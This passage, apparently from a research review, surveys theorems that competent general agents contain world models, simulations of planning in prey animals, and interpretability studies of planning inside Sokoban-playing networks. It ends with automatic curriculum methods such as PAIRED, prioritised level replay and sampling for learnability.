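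In the proof, N attempts at a transition make a goal of depth 2N + 1. A goal of depth 201 is therefore long but repetitive, with 100 presses of the same button and a return to the machine before each, rather than 201 different steps. The proof also uses only a small subset of the goals, roughly equal in number to the depth, so an agent's model can be recovered even if the agent is far from universally competent.

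### Why short-sighted agents need no model

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the very next state need not have a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. For example, it can pick the better of two buttons without knowing whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. When every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. No method can therefore put any bound on the probabilities from the choices of a short-sighted agent, even a perfect one.

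To choose consistently well between plans for longer goals, an agent has to be sensitive to the actual probability that each step succeeds, because small errors in these probabilities accumulate over the steps. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a route with three steps that each succeed 90% of the time, or by a single awkward reach that succeeds 70% of the time. The three-step route works about 73% of the time, so it is slightly better. If each of its steps succeeded 88% of the time, the route would work about 68% of the time, and the reach would be better.

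To learn to perform well on long-horizon tasks with several dependent sub-goals, an agent must learn how its world works. Training on one-step tasks does not force it to do so, however many are added.

### Testing the theorem and extending it

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then recovered probabilities from each agent's policy using a simpler procedure than the one in the proof. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in these probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the maximum depth to 600 barely reduced these errors, to 0.155 and 0.031, so by then the agents' experience was limiting accuracy.

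All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet an observer could still recover a model from their behaviour. This is encouraging because real agents are uneven in the same way. But the agents had an explicit model from the start of the test and planned with it, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a model-free agent would acquire one.

The theorem also assumes an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, the result holds if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could always toss a coin between the two bets and still meet the standard, so its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for agents that randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.2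 and depth 201, the bound is about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that never does.

The extension to partial observation has limited use for robots. It holds when goals refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent cannot see that state, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can do as well as possible by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually get back to the machine. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that it fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, even an ideal agent can ignore how the hidden states change. A coffee robot has limited time and partial sight, so neither version of the theorem fits it closely.

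Cifuentes showed that a less demanding form of competence is enough. The original proof uses goals with huge numbers of alternatives, but goals with only two suffice. For agents that do not randomise, the error then shrinks faster as the goals' depth n increases, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not how the agent uses it, as Richens and colleagues state explicitly. An agent could look up the right action for every history and goal in an enormous table. Anyone querying that agent would recover an accurate world model, even though the agent never compares two futures. In any sizeable environment, such a table would be too large for a real network, so a competent agent must compress the information somehow. Computing plans from a compact model is one plausible way, but only examining particular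 networks can settle how they do it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find such an agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents could acquire world models because doing well across many training tasks requires them. An agent without the information can't reach a low failure rate on deep goals, which gives a favourable answer to Ngo's first question. His second question, whether small improvements lead to that low failure rate, remains open.

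The result also concerns new goals in a fixed environment. Combining it with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, the paper concludes that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a lamp on the coffee machine is always lit when the plate is hot. For any goal in that kitchen, the robot only needs to know that the two go together. If someone replaces the lamp with a broken one, the robot needs to know that the lamp does not heat the plate. Varying only the goals in one kitchen may therefore produce a robot that can achieve any goal there but is unprepared for a different kitchen.

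The theorem doesn't cover irreversible moves either, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that smashes a cup can't get back to the state where the cup was whole.

### Enough sight and time to think ahead

Planning helps only if the agent can see far enough to make predictions and has time to finish planning before it must act. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulated animals to study why land animals seem to plan more than fish do. Sight reaches about 100 times further in air than in water. A fish often has about a second to respond to what it sees. *A short natural history of mental time travels* describes how objects in water appear suddenly and already within striking range, which favours quick reactions. On land, an animal can spot a predator long before it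 arrives.

In the simulations, a prey animal crosses a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety while a predator hunts it. The predator is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It heads for the prey 75% of the time and moves at random otherwise. Prey that plan use tree search to simulate up to 5,000 future states before every move. Prey that rely on habit pick a complete route that has worked before, favouring those that earned the most reward, and follow it to the end whatever the predator does. Mugan and MacIver took these routes from the planner's own successful escapes so that worse training would not put the habit-based prey at a disadvantage.

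The first set of simulations used an open grid, like open water, and let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often and gained more from extra planning. But habit did about as well as planning at every range, because nearly all successful escapes followed the edge of the grid, so a stored route was good enough.

The researchers then added obstacles, with ten levels of clutter and 20 random layouts at each. Only the obstacles now limited how far the prey could see. They measured clutter by entropy, which is zero on an empty grid and rises as obstacles fill it. At low clutter (0.0 to 0.3) and high clutter (0.7 to 0.9), the survival rates of planners and habitual prey did not differ significantly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, planners survived significantly more often (p < 0.0001). Nearly empty grids have one good route along the edge, and crowded grids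 have few routes. In between, there are many routes, and the best one depends on where the predator goes. The planning prey hid behind obstacles and lured the predator to the wrong side of them, which prey following a fixed route could not do reliably.

Planning's advantage required both long sight and moderate clutter. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to five cells or fewer in the layouts with the most varied escapes, planning did no better than habit had done with unrestricted sight. The prey knew too little about the predator's position for its predictions to help much.

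The prey did not have to plan all the time, though. One version followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when it entered or crossed open, well-connected areas. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of a prey that always planned. This resembles LeCun's proposal to use a reactive policy for familiar tasks and full planning for the rest.

Time is the harder constraint. If all four directions are open, simulating 5,000 states is enough to look only about six moves ahead, but safety was at least 14 moves away. There are about 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves. The planners therefore made partial plans and revised them as they went, and a robot that has to act within a second will have to do the same.

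Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model even in simple surroundings if it had to succeed at varied tasks without repeated attempts, for instance because failure meant death. Failure also meant death in Mugan and MacIver's open grid, but stored routes still worked there. This is compatible with the suggestion because the prey had the same goal in every episode. Danger alone did not make planning worthwhile in that grid because a single goal in open terrain required too little planning.

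The study is at best suggestive about how planning evolved. Mugan and MacIver sorted their random layouts into land and water habitats by comparing the gaps between obstacles with those in overhead views of real places. Planning beat habit in the 139 layouts that resembled land, but not in the 70 that resembled sparse coastal water or the 42 that resembled reefs and dense seagrass. Planning helped most in layouts that resembled savanna. But real animals, unlike the simulated ones, had bodies, a sense of smell and a long evolutionary history, and the researchers think it likely that planning first evolved in less hurried situations, such as finding food by scent. Any account of how planning evolved is also subject to the observer selection effect that Ngo described.

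The larger limitation for AI is that no agent in the simulations had to learn to plan. The prey started with a search procedure, a complete map and an accurate model of the predator. The results therefore show where planning helps an agent that can already plan, but leave open whether training in such terrain would teach an agent to plan. The habitual prey was also a weak baseline, because it could not change course when the predator moved. The study did not test a model-free agent trained to respond to the predator's position, which might recover some of the planner's advantage in moderate clutter.

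## Planning inside networks trained without a planner

The prey in Mugan and MacIver's simulations could search from the start. Researchers have often used the puzzle game Sokoban to test whether training alone can produce a similar ability. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. Stepping towards a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes, so one early push can make the level unsolvable.

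The scoring encourages such mistakes. The agent earns 1 point for every box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses a little for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target brings an immediate reward, even if that box then blocks the only way to another target.

### A network that updates several times per move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained model-free agents on 900,000 generated Sokoban levels. Their best network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a memory from one move to the next, with a set of numbers for each square of the board. At every update, the network recalculates a square's numbers from the board image, the old numbers for that square and its neighbours, and a summary of the whole board. The standard version has three layers of memory and updates all of them three times per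 move, so information can spread across the board before the agent acts.

The researchers did not program a search procedure or a model of how boxes move. But the network's layout suits Sokoban, because what happens to a square depends only on the squares around it.

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on held-out levels of the same game. Three of those networks had a structure modelled on a planning procedure.

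| Network | Structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Memory laid out like the board, three updates per move | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Learned world model that simulates futures | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Memory not laid out like the board | 5% | 74% |
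| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Layers that imitate a route-finding algorithm | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with a planning structure did worse than the plain convolutional network. I2A had reached 90% in its original study, and Guez and colleagues attribute the difference to how they trained it. Size does not explain the DRC's lead, since the ResNet had about 26 times as many parameters.

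The researchers judged planning by behaviour, including how well the agent handled unfamiliar levels and whether extra computation helped it. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the agent had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept updating, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels (those a smaller DRC had failed in ten attempts). A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve with the extra steps.

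Learned rules of thumb might still produce this behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC they had trained themselves. Their agent solves 97.3% of held-out levels of ordinary difficulty.

### Reading the plan from single squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store a plan as local facts about squares. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. They got the correct answers by recording the agent on 3,000 levels, then trained probes to predict each square's answers from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square.

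The probes' F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each direction. Baseline probes given the same square of the actual board scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth. This comparison favors the network, because a single square of the board contains very little information. But baseline probes given a three-by-three patch of the board still scored only about 0.4. Probes that read a larger patch of the network's memory did little better than those that read one square, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

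The researchers also tested whether the network stores a list of upcoming moves. Probes that read a layer's entire memory predicted the agent's next ten actions only somewhat better than probes that read the board. The network seems to store its plan more as directions tied to locations on the board than as a list of moves.

The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. In Bush and colleagues' examples, several routes grow at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they meet. In one level, the arrows first trace an impossible short route, then change to a longer one. In another, they change to lead a box to a different target. The agent also adapts its plan in levels where walls appear and disappear, which an agent replaying a stored route could not do.

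These are selected cases, but the researchers also used 1,000 levels to measure how plans improve. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

Bush and colleagues checked that the arrows guide the agent by editing them. They designed two types of level, each with a short solution and a longer one, and made 200 levels of each type, counting rotations and reflections. In one type, the agent can take either of two paths to the boxes, and in the other, it can push the last box to its target along either of two routes. The agent takes the shorter way when the arrows aren't edited.

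The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | Same, random pattern | Box takes the long route | Same, random pattern |
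|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, presumably because any disturbance on the short path can steer the agent away from it. Their results varied widely from one pattern to another. The edits based on the probes still worked far more often, and the remaining arrows changed to fit the new route. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the probes alone provide.

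But the levels were easy, and both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They trained their own DRC and edited its plans on the hard levels, which a strong DRC had failed to solve. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent pushed it in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

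Many of the failures were pushes that would have got the box stuck. The network may have detected the problem and corrected the plan, as a planner should. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the network may have malfunctioned because they edited only one square, and the old plan in the rest of its memory contradicted the edit.

Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 7.1% of cases, compared with over 90% in the easier levels. A likely reason is that the agent's path depends on which box it has to push next. In the levels designed by Bush and colleagues, both paths led to the same boxes, so changing the path did not conflict with the plan for the boxes.

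Both studies conclude that the network has a plan and acts on it. They are not fully independent, since they took place at about the same time and share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

### Time to think

In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, though the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels the agent could solve only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps apparently let the agent extend its plan far enough to detect that the early push would cause trouble.

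Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then stayed steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Bush and colleagues checked their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million. The more accurately they could read the agent's plan, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time. Two abilities that both improve with training would correlate anyway, so this result supports the editing experiments but would be weak evidence on its own.

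At the start of some levels, the trained agent also gains time to think by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such detours on medium levels, most of which began within the first five moves. The plan readable from the network was worse than usual when a detour began and improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early detours disappeared.

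They then retrained the network in a version of the game that penalized standing still less than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the agent stood still instead of circling, but its total time on the two stayed about the same. So most of the circling seems to serve a purpose.

This behaviour depends on the environment. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level, so a short delay loses far fewer points than a ruined level. The board also stays still while the agent thinks, whereas a robot that has just knocked over a milk carton can't pause to think without the milk continuing to spill.

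### Whether the network searches

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires the agent to evaluate its plans. The evidence that it does so is weaker than the evidence that it forms plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation from how the plans change when a route is impossible or another is better. They think the procedure resembles a parallel search from both ends.

Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that the network searches, in the sense of generating several plans, estimating the value of each and choosing the best. They looked for an estimate of each plan's value inside the network and did not find one. The thinking time a level required also did not correspond to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the network might search in a way they did not test for.

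Both groups' findings fit a network that keeps one draft plan and repairs its faults. To repair a route that runs into a wall, the network needs some information about what a push will do, but it doesn't need to hold two complete plans and compare them. Whether this is planning in the full sense depends on whether successive drafts count as alternatives. A rule of thumb that reacts only to the current board is no longer a good explanation, because Taufeeque and colleagues could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

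Hand-coded search guided by a network still solves more of the hardest levels than a trained network alone. Guez and colleagues report that a nine-layer DRC solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours.

### What the game and the network each contribute

The Sokoban studies fit the view that an environment with many levels and irreversible mistakes rewards planning. But they mostly keep the game's rules fixed and change the network, so they test the effect of architecture much better than the effect of the environment.

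The comparison of seven networks counts against the strong claim that the environment determines whether a network learns to plan. Every network faced the same boxes, rewards and irreversible mistakes, yet their success rates ranged from 56% to 99%. Memory was not enough for a high success rate either. The flat LSTM had memory but solved only 74% of levels, while networks without memory solved more than 90%.

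Follow-up studies suggest that repeated updates within a move are not essential for planning. In tests by Bush and colleagues, a nine-layer DRC that updates only once per move solved 94.2% of levels, and thinking time improved its performance on medium levels by 5.3%. A one-layer version with nine updates per move solved 84.9% and improved by only 0.8%. The researchers could read plans in both networks and change their behaviour by editing those plans.

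Bush and colleagues also examined a ResNet, which has no memory and must compute its plan afresh at every move. Probes predicted box movements more accurately with each layer up to about the tenth, and the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth. The network seems to plan the box movements first, then the agent's path. Editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour here too, but they call the evidence preliminary. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that guides behaviour in a ResNet, although most of their other findings about the DRC did not carry over to it.

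The DRCs and the ResNets process the board as a grid and update each square from its neighbours. This built-in fit with the game may matter more than recurrence. It is still help from the designer, though much weaker help than the planner LeCun wants to build in.

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the success rate of the standard DRC was 6.5% lower on held-out levels than on the training levels. For a version with one layer and one update per move, the gap was 33.5%. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues think that a larger set acts as a natural curriculum, much as Cobbe and colleagues suggested for Procgen. If so, variety helps an agent discover solutions and also keeps it from memorising them. But in these experiments Guez and colleagues measured how many levels the networks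 solved, and did not look for plans inside the networks.

Training the same DRC in a version of Sokoban where the agent can pull boxes as well as push them would directly test the environment's effect. The agent could undo pushes, so trial and error would work much better. If irreversibility is what makes planning useful, the readable plans should be shorter, appear later or not appear at all.

### The same network in other games

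Guez and colleagues trained DRCs from scratch on several other games, and the network's advantage varied by game. In simple mazes, the value iteration network learned faster at first, solving 80% after a million steps compared with the DRC's 30%, but the DRC finished slightly ahead. In five Atari games, the DRC clearly beat networks with a flat memory in two and roughly matched them in the other three. These scores do not show whether the DRC planned.

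Bush and colleagues looked for plans in one other game, Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They trained a DRC with the same number of layers and updates as their Sokoban agent. Using probes, the researchers could read little about where the agent would go during the rest of the episode, but they could read its route when they limited the probes to the next 16 steps.

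A shorter plan makes sense in Mini PacMan, where a route can become useless as soon as a ghost turns a corner. In Sokoban, boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so a plan for the whole level stays valid. This is the closest these studies come to comparing one type of network's plans in two environments, and it suggests that the environment affects how far ahead the network plans. But Bush and colleagues chose the 16-step version after their first attempt had failed, and they describe the results as very preliminary. The games also differ in size, rewards and the number of moving objects, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference in planning.

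Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead inside the network of the chess program Leela. Unlike the Sokoban agents, that network had a planner to imitate, because it learns from games that Leela plays using a tree search.

### Foraging under threat

ForageWorld is closer to the conditions an animal or a household robot faces. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed model-free agents in this world of 96 by 96 squares, where an agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food runs out in one place and returns later, so the agent must move on and come back. It earns the full reward only while its health, food, water and energy are all above half. Every episode has a new layout.

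The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers analyzed 7,978 choices by five agents to learn why an agent returned to one food patch and not another. Agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, the food in this world. They had a weaker tendency to avoid patches where they had met predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

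The researchers also trained probes on the network's memory. From its state at one moment, the probes could estimate the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future with better than chance accuracy.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this behaviour as "planning-like", which is a weaker claim than the one about Sokoban. A probe could also forecast the position of an agent with fixed habits. Learned values could explain the choice of food patches if the agent had learned that recently visited places with many cows tend to provide food. The researchers report no experiment in which editing the predicted position changed where the agent went.

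The predictions also depended on an extra training task. Besides pursuing reward, most of the agents had to estimate their position relative to where they started. When the researchers removed this task, the probes did no better than chance, so reward alone had not produced a map or a plan that the probes could decode. The agents still moved in much the same way, which makes it doubtful that the information the probes had decoded earlier guided their movement.

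ForageWorld does offer some evidence about the role of the environment. Removing the position task lowered the agents' performance in large arenas, where they could get lost, but not in small ones. Knowing its position is only one ability a planner might need, and the designers had to train it with a separate objective. An environment can thus make an ability valuable without ensuring that reward alone will teach it, which is also the difference between Ngo's two questions.

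### How far the planning reaches

The DRC's planning carries over to some levels unlike those it trained on. It can handle more boxes and, after a modification, larger boards. The part of the network that selects moves accepts only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the memory. They did not retrain the memory. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 levels from the same outside collections that fit within the original size.

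The modified network was tested on a simple type of level with one long zigzag path. It solved every such level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however much computing time it had. A general search procedure should not have this size limit, so the network probably learned an approximation that works over limited distances.

All of these are still levels of Sokoban, with the same rules about pushing. The researchers trained new networks for Boxworld, Mini PacMan and the Atari games, so the results don't show that an agent that has learned to plan in one game will plan in another, or even learn the second game faster. The agent also sees the whole board, its moves always work as intended, and its goal is the same in every episode, none of which is true in an unfamiliar kitchen. Guez and colleagues left open whether such planning would work in environments as complex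 as the real world, and Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

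## How automatic curricula choose training levels

The large set of Sokoban levels may have acted as a curriculum by accident, but an algorithm can also choose levels to form one. If Ngo is right that training often gets stuck on narrow skills, well-chosen levels might provide the intermediate steps to general skills.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer supplies an environment and decides which settings to leave open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A *teacher* algorithm fills in these settings to produce a level, and the agent being trained, the *student*, learns in that level. The teacher then chooses new settings, usually based on how the student did, so nobody has to pick the levels by hand.

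The simplest teacher draws every setting at random, regardless of how the student performs. Roboticists also use this method, called domain randomisation, to prepare robots for differences between simulation and reality. However, useful levels may be rare. Blocks scattered at random over a grid seldom line up into corridors, so the student may never practise on anything like a real maze. A teacher that tries to minimise the student's reward can instead make levels too hard. If it walls off the goal, no agent could solve the level, and the student learns nothing from it.

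Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that maximises *regret*, the gap between the best achievable result on a level and the student's own. Regret is zero on impossible levels, where no agent could do better, and on levels the student has mastered.

### PAIRED and the second agent

To calculate regret, a teacher needs to know the best achievable result, which it usually doesn't. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, uses a second agent, the *antagonist*, to estimate it:

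1. The teacher builds a level by placing the student, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the student's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The teacher and the antagonist receive the regret as a reward, and the student receives it as a penalty.

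The teacher gets no reward for a level that the student and the antagonist both fail or both solve easily. It gets the most reward for levels that only the antagonist can solve. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest of these levels give the teacher the largest reward, because the antagonist finishes them sooner. Once the student solves these levels as well as the antagonist does, the teacher no longer gets a reward for them and has to build harder ones.

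Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in grid mazes where the student sees only a small area around itself. The paths through PAIRED's mazes grew longer during training, and so did the paths that the student could complete. Students trained with random sampling or a reward-minimising teacher made little progress towards completing longer paths. The researchers then tested the students on mazes that people had designed. In Labyrinth, PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the reward-minimising teacher and 0% for random sampling. In Maze, PAIRED's students succeeded in 18% of trials and the other students in none. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from five training runs with ten trials per run, but random sampling clearly failed to prepare students for long corridors.

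### Replaying and editing levels

Many later methods have no trained teacher. They generate levels at random and select the useful ones. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced this approach in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). It alternates between finding levels and reusing them:

1. With a fixed probability, the program draws new random levels, runs the student on them and gives each a score.
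2. It stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer of limited size.
3. The rest of the time, it trains the student on stored levels, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used for a long time.
4. It updates the scores of the levels it has just used.

The original score was the size of the errors in the student's predictions of its own reward. On the 16 Procgen games, the method beat uniform sampling when it combined this score with the time since a level's last use, but did considerably worse than uniform sampling when it used either one alone.

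Later versions replaced the score with estimates of regret. *Maximum Monte Carlo* treats the student's best past result on a level as the best achievable, then subtracts the result the student now predicts. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which the student did better than it predicted.

ACCEL extends this loop by making small random edits to levels. After the student replays a level, the program moves a wall or an object, scores the new version and stores it if the score is high. Over many edits, simple levels can develop into difficult ones. ACCEL was tested on mazes and a simulated two-legged walker.

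Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, tested how far such edits can go. Their teachers choose both a level and a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When a program draws levels and tasks separately, most combinations are impossible. For example, the task may require a red door in a level with no doors. Students trained by random sampling solved almost none of the test problems. One version of ACCEL started with single rooms, one object and one-step tasks, so all further complexity had to come from edits. Students trained with this version still performed strongly on 150 problems the researchers designed by hand.

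### Regret and learnability in numbers

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue for a different score, *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the student solves with probability p. Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the student could still improve.

Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and a perfect agent always succeeds on any level that has a solution.

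| Level | Success rate p | Learnability | True regret | Regret if the teacher assumes a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A teacher that maximises learnability chooses the medium level and scores the hard and nearly mastered levels equally. A teacher that maximises true regret chooses the hard level, where the student has the most to gain. But the student succeeds on the hard level only about once in 20 attempts, so it may learn slowly.

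The impossible level has a true regret of zero. A teacher that wrongly treats it as solvable calculates a regret of 1, more than for any solvable level, and will keep assigning it. Rutherford and colleagues tested a teacher that scores levels by 1 − p. It did as well as one that uses learnability when given only solvable levels, but performed poorly when choosing from all levels because it favoured impossible ones.

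Learnability avoids this problem, but the teacher has to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. A student with a success rate of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.95¹⁰). The teacher then can't distinguish the hard level from an impossible one and gives it a score of zero. Maximum Monte Carlo has a similar problem, because the student's best past result stays at zero until the student first succeeds.

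The algorithm that Rutherford and colleagues built on this score, *sampling for learnability*, is simple:

1. The student attempts 5,000 random levels without learning from them.
2. The program keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. The student trains for 50 rounds, with half its levels from this set and half new random ones.
4. The program discards the set and starts again.

The researchers adjusted these default numbers for some environments. Other researchers have since used learnability to choose practice problems for language models.

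### What minimax regret guarantees

The main theoretical attraction of regret is a guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved. It applies at an equilibrium where neither the student, the antagonist nor the teacher can do better by changing its policy alone, and the antagonist and teacher cannot do better by changing theirs together. At such an equilibrium, the student has a *minimax regret* policy, whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

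Under some conditions, a policy that minimizes its maximum regret solves every solvable level. Suppose successes earn between 0.9 and 1, failures earn between 0 and 0.05, and at least one policy solves every solvable level. That policy's regret never exceeds 0.1. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least 0.85 there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

Training may never reach this equilibrium, because agents that learn against each other do not always converge. If the antagonist and the teacher fail to coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist, which may be weak.

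A different problem arises when the robot can't see everything it needs to. Imagine two kitchens that look identical from the door, but one has the coffee capsules in the left cupboard and the other has them in the right. If the robot has time to open only one cupboard, no policy can succeed in both kitchens. An agent that knew which kitchen it was in would always succeed, so training can't eliminate the robot's regret. A regret-maximising teacher could keep returning to these kitchens even though the robot has nothing left to learn there. Rutherford and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Beukman and others, which found that even exact regret can stall training when it doesn't match what the student can learn.

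The minimax regret guarantee also covers only levels that the teacher can build. For example, if every hob in the teacher's kitchens heats every pot, the guarantee does not cover a kitchen with an induction hob, which heats only magnetic pots.

### How well teachers estimate regret

Rutherford and colleagues checked the common estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot crosses a cluttered area of 11 by 11 metres using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over the range of success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo scores correlated slightly with success rate but not with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that a robot with such a limited view predicts its own reward badly, so any estimate based on those predictions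 is unreliable.

As a result, the students spent much of their time on levels they could already solve. On average over training, they succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts at the levels stored by prioritised level replay and ACCEL. Those levels had an average learnability of 0.01 to 0.02. Random levels averaged 0.01 for the student that trained with sampling for learnability, so selecting levels by estimated regret seems to have been little better than choosing them at random. The levels selected by sampling for learnability averaged 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25.

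Random sampling was also hard to beat. When Rutherford and colleagues tested the students on 10,000 random solvable levels, students trained with every method solved the vast majority. The methods differed on the small share of levels where each did worst, and sampling for learnability did best on those. With four robots sharing the space, sampling for learnability beat random sampling, but the regret-based methods did not. In ordinary mazes, most methods scored about the same on hand-designed tests. The researchers tuned the basic training settings for random sampling and reused them for every method, which may have favored random sampling.

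These results are consistent with the failures of random sampling in Labyrinth and on the task-and-level pairs. A teacher can add little by choosing among random levels if most of them are solvable and useful for training, but its choice matters more when useful levels are rare.

Sampling for learnability also depends on a fast simulator. In JaxNav, each of the 5,000 trial levels runs for 2,000 steps of a tenth of a second. One real robot would have to drive for more than 11 days to complete a single round of these trials, before any training on the chosen levels.

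### Larger levels with locked doors

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied a maze environment in which useful levels are rare. They added a key and a locked door to the usual grid. In most random levels, the student can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few, the door blocks the only route and the student must fetch the key first. Such levels become harder to find by random sampling as the grid grows.

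Mead and colleagues point out that positive value loss favours levels where the student does better than it predicted, although on difficult levels it usually does worse. Their own estimate of regret compares an episode's outcome with the best outcome the student expected at any point during it. If the student reaches a position where it expects to succeed and then fails, the drop counts towards the level's regret. Levels that the student has never solved score zero, which keeps impossible levels out of training.

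Another method returns to training the teacher, as in PAIRED. Teachers like PAIRED's learn slowly because they get feedback on a level only after placing every object, and they tend to produce levels that are too similar. The new teacher builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so it can receive rewards throughout the episode and doesn't build areas the student never sees.

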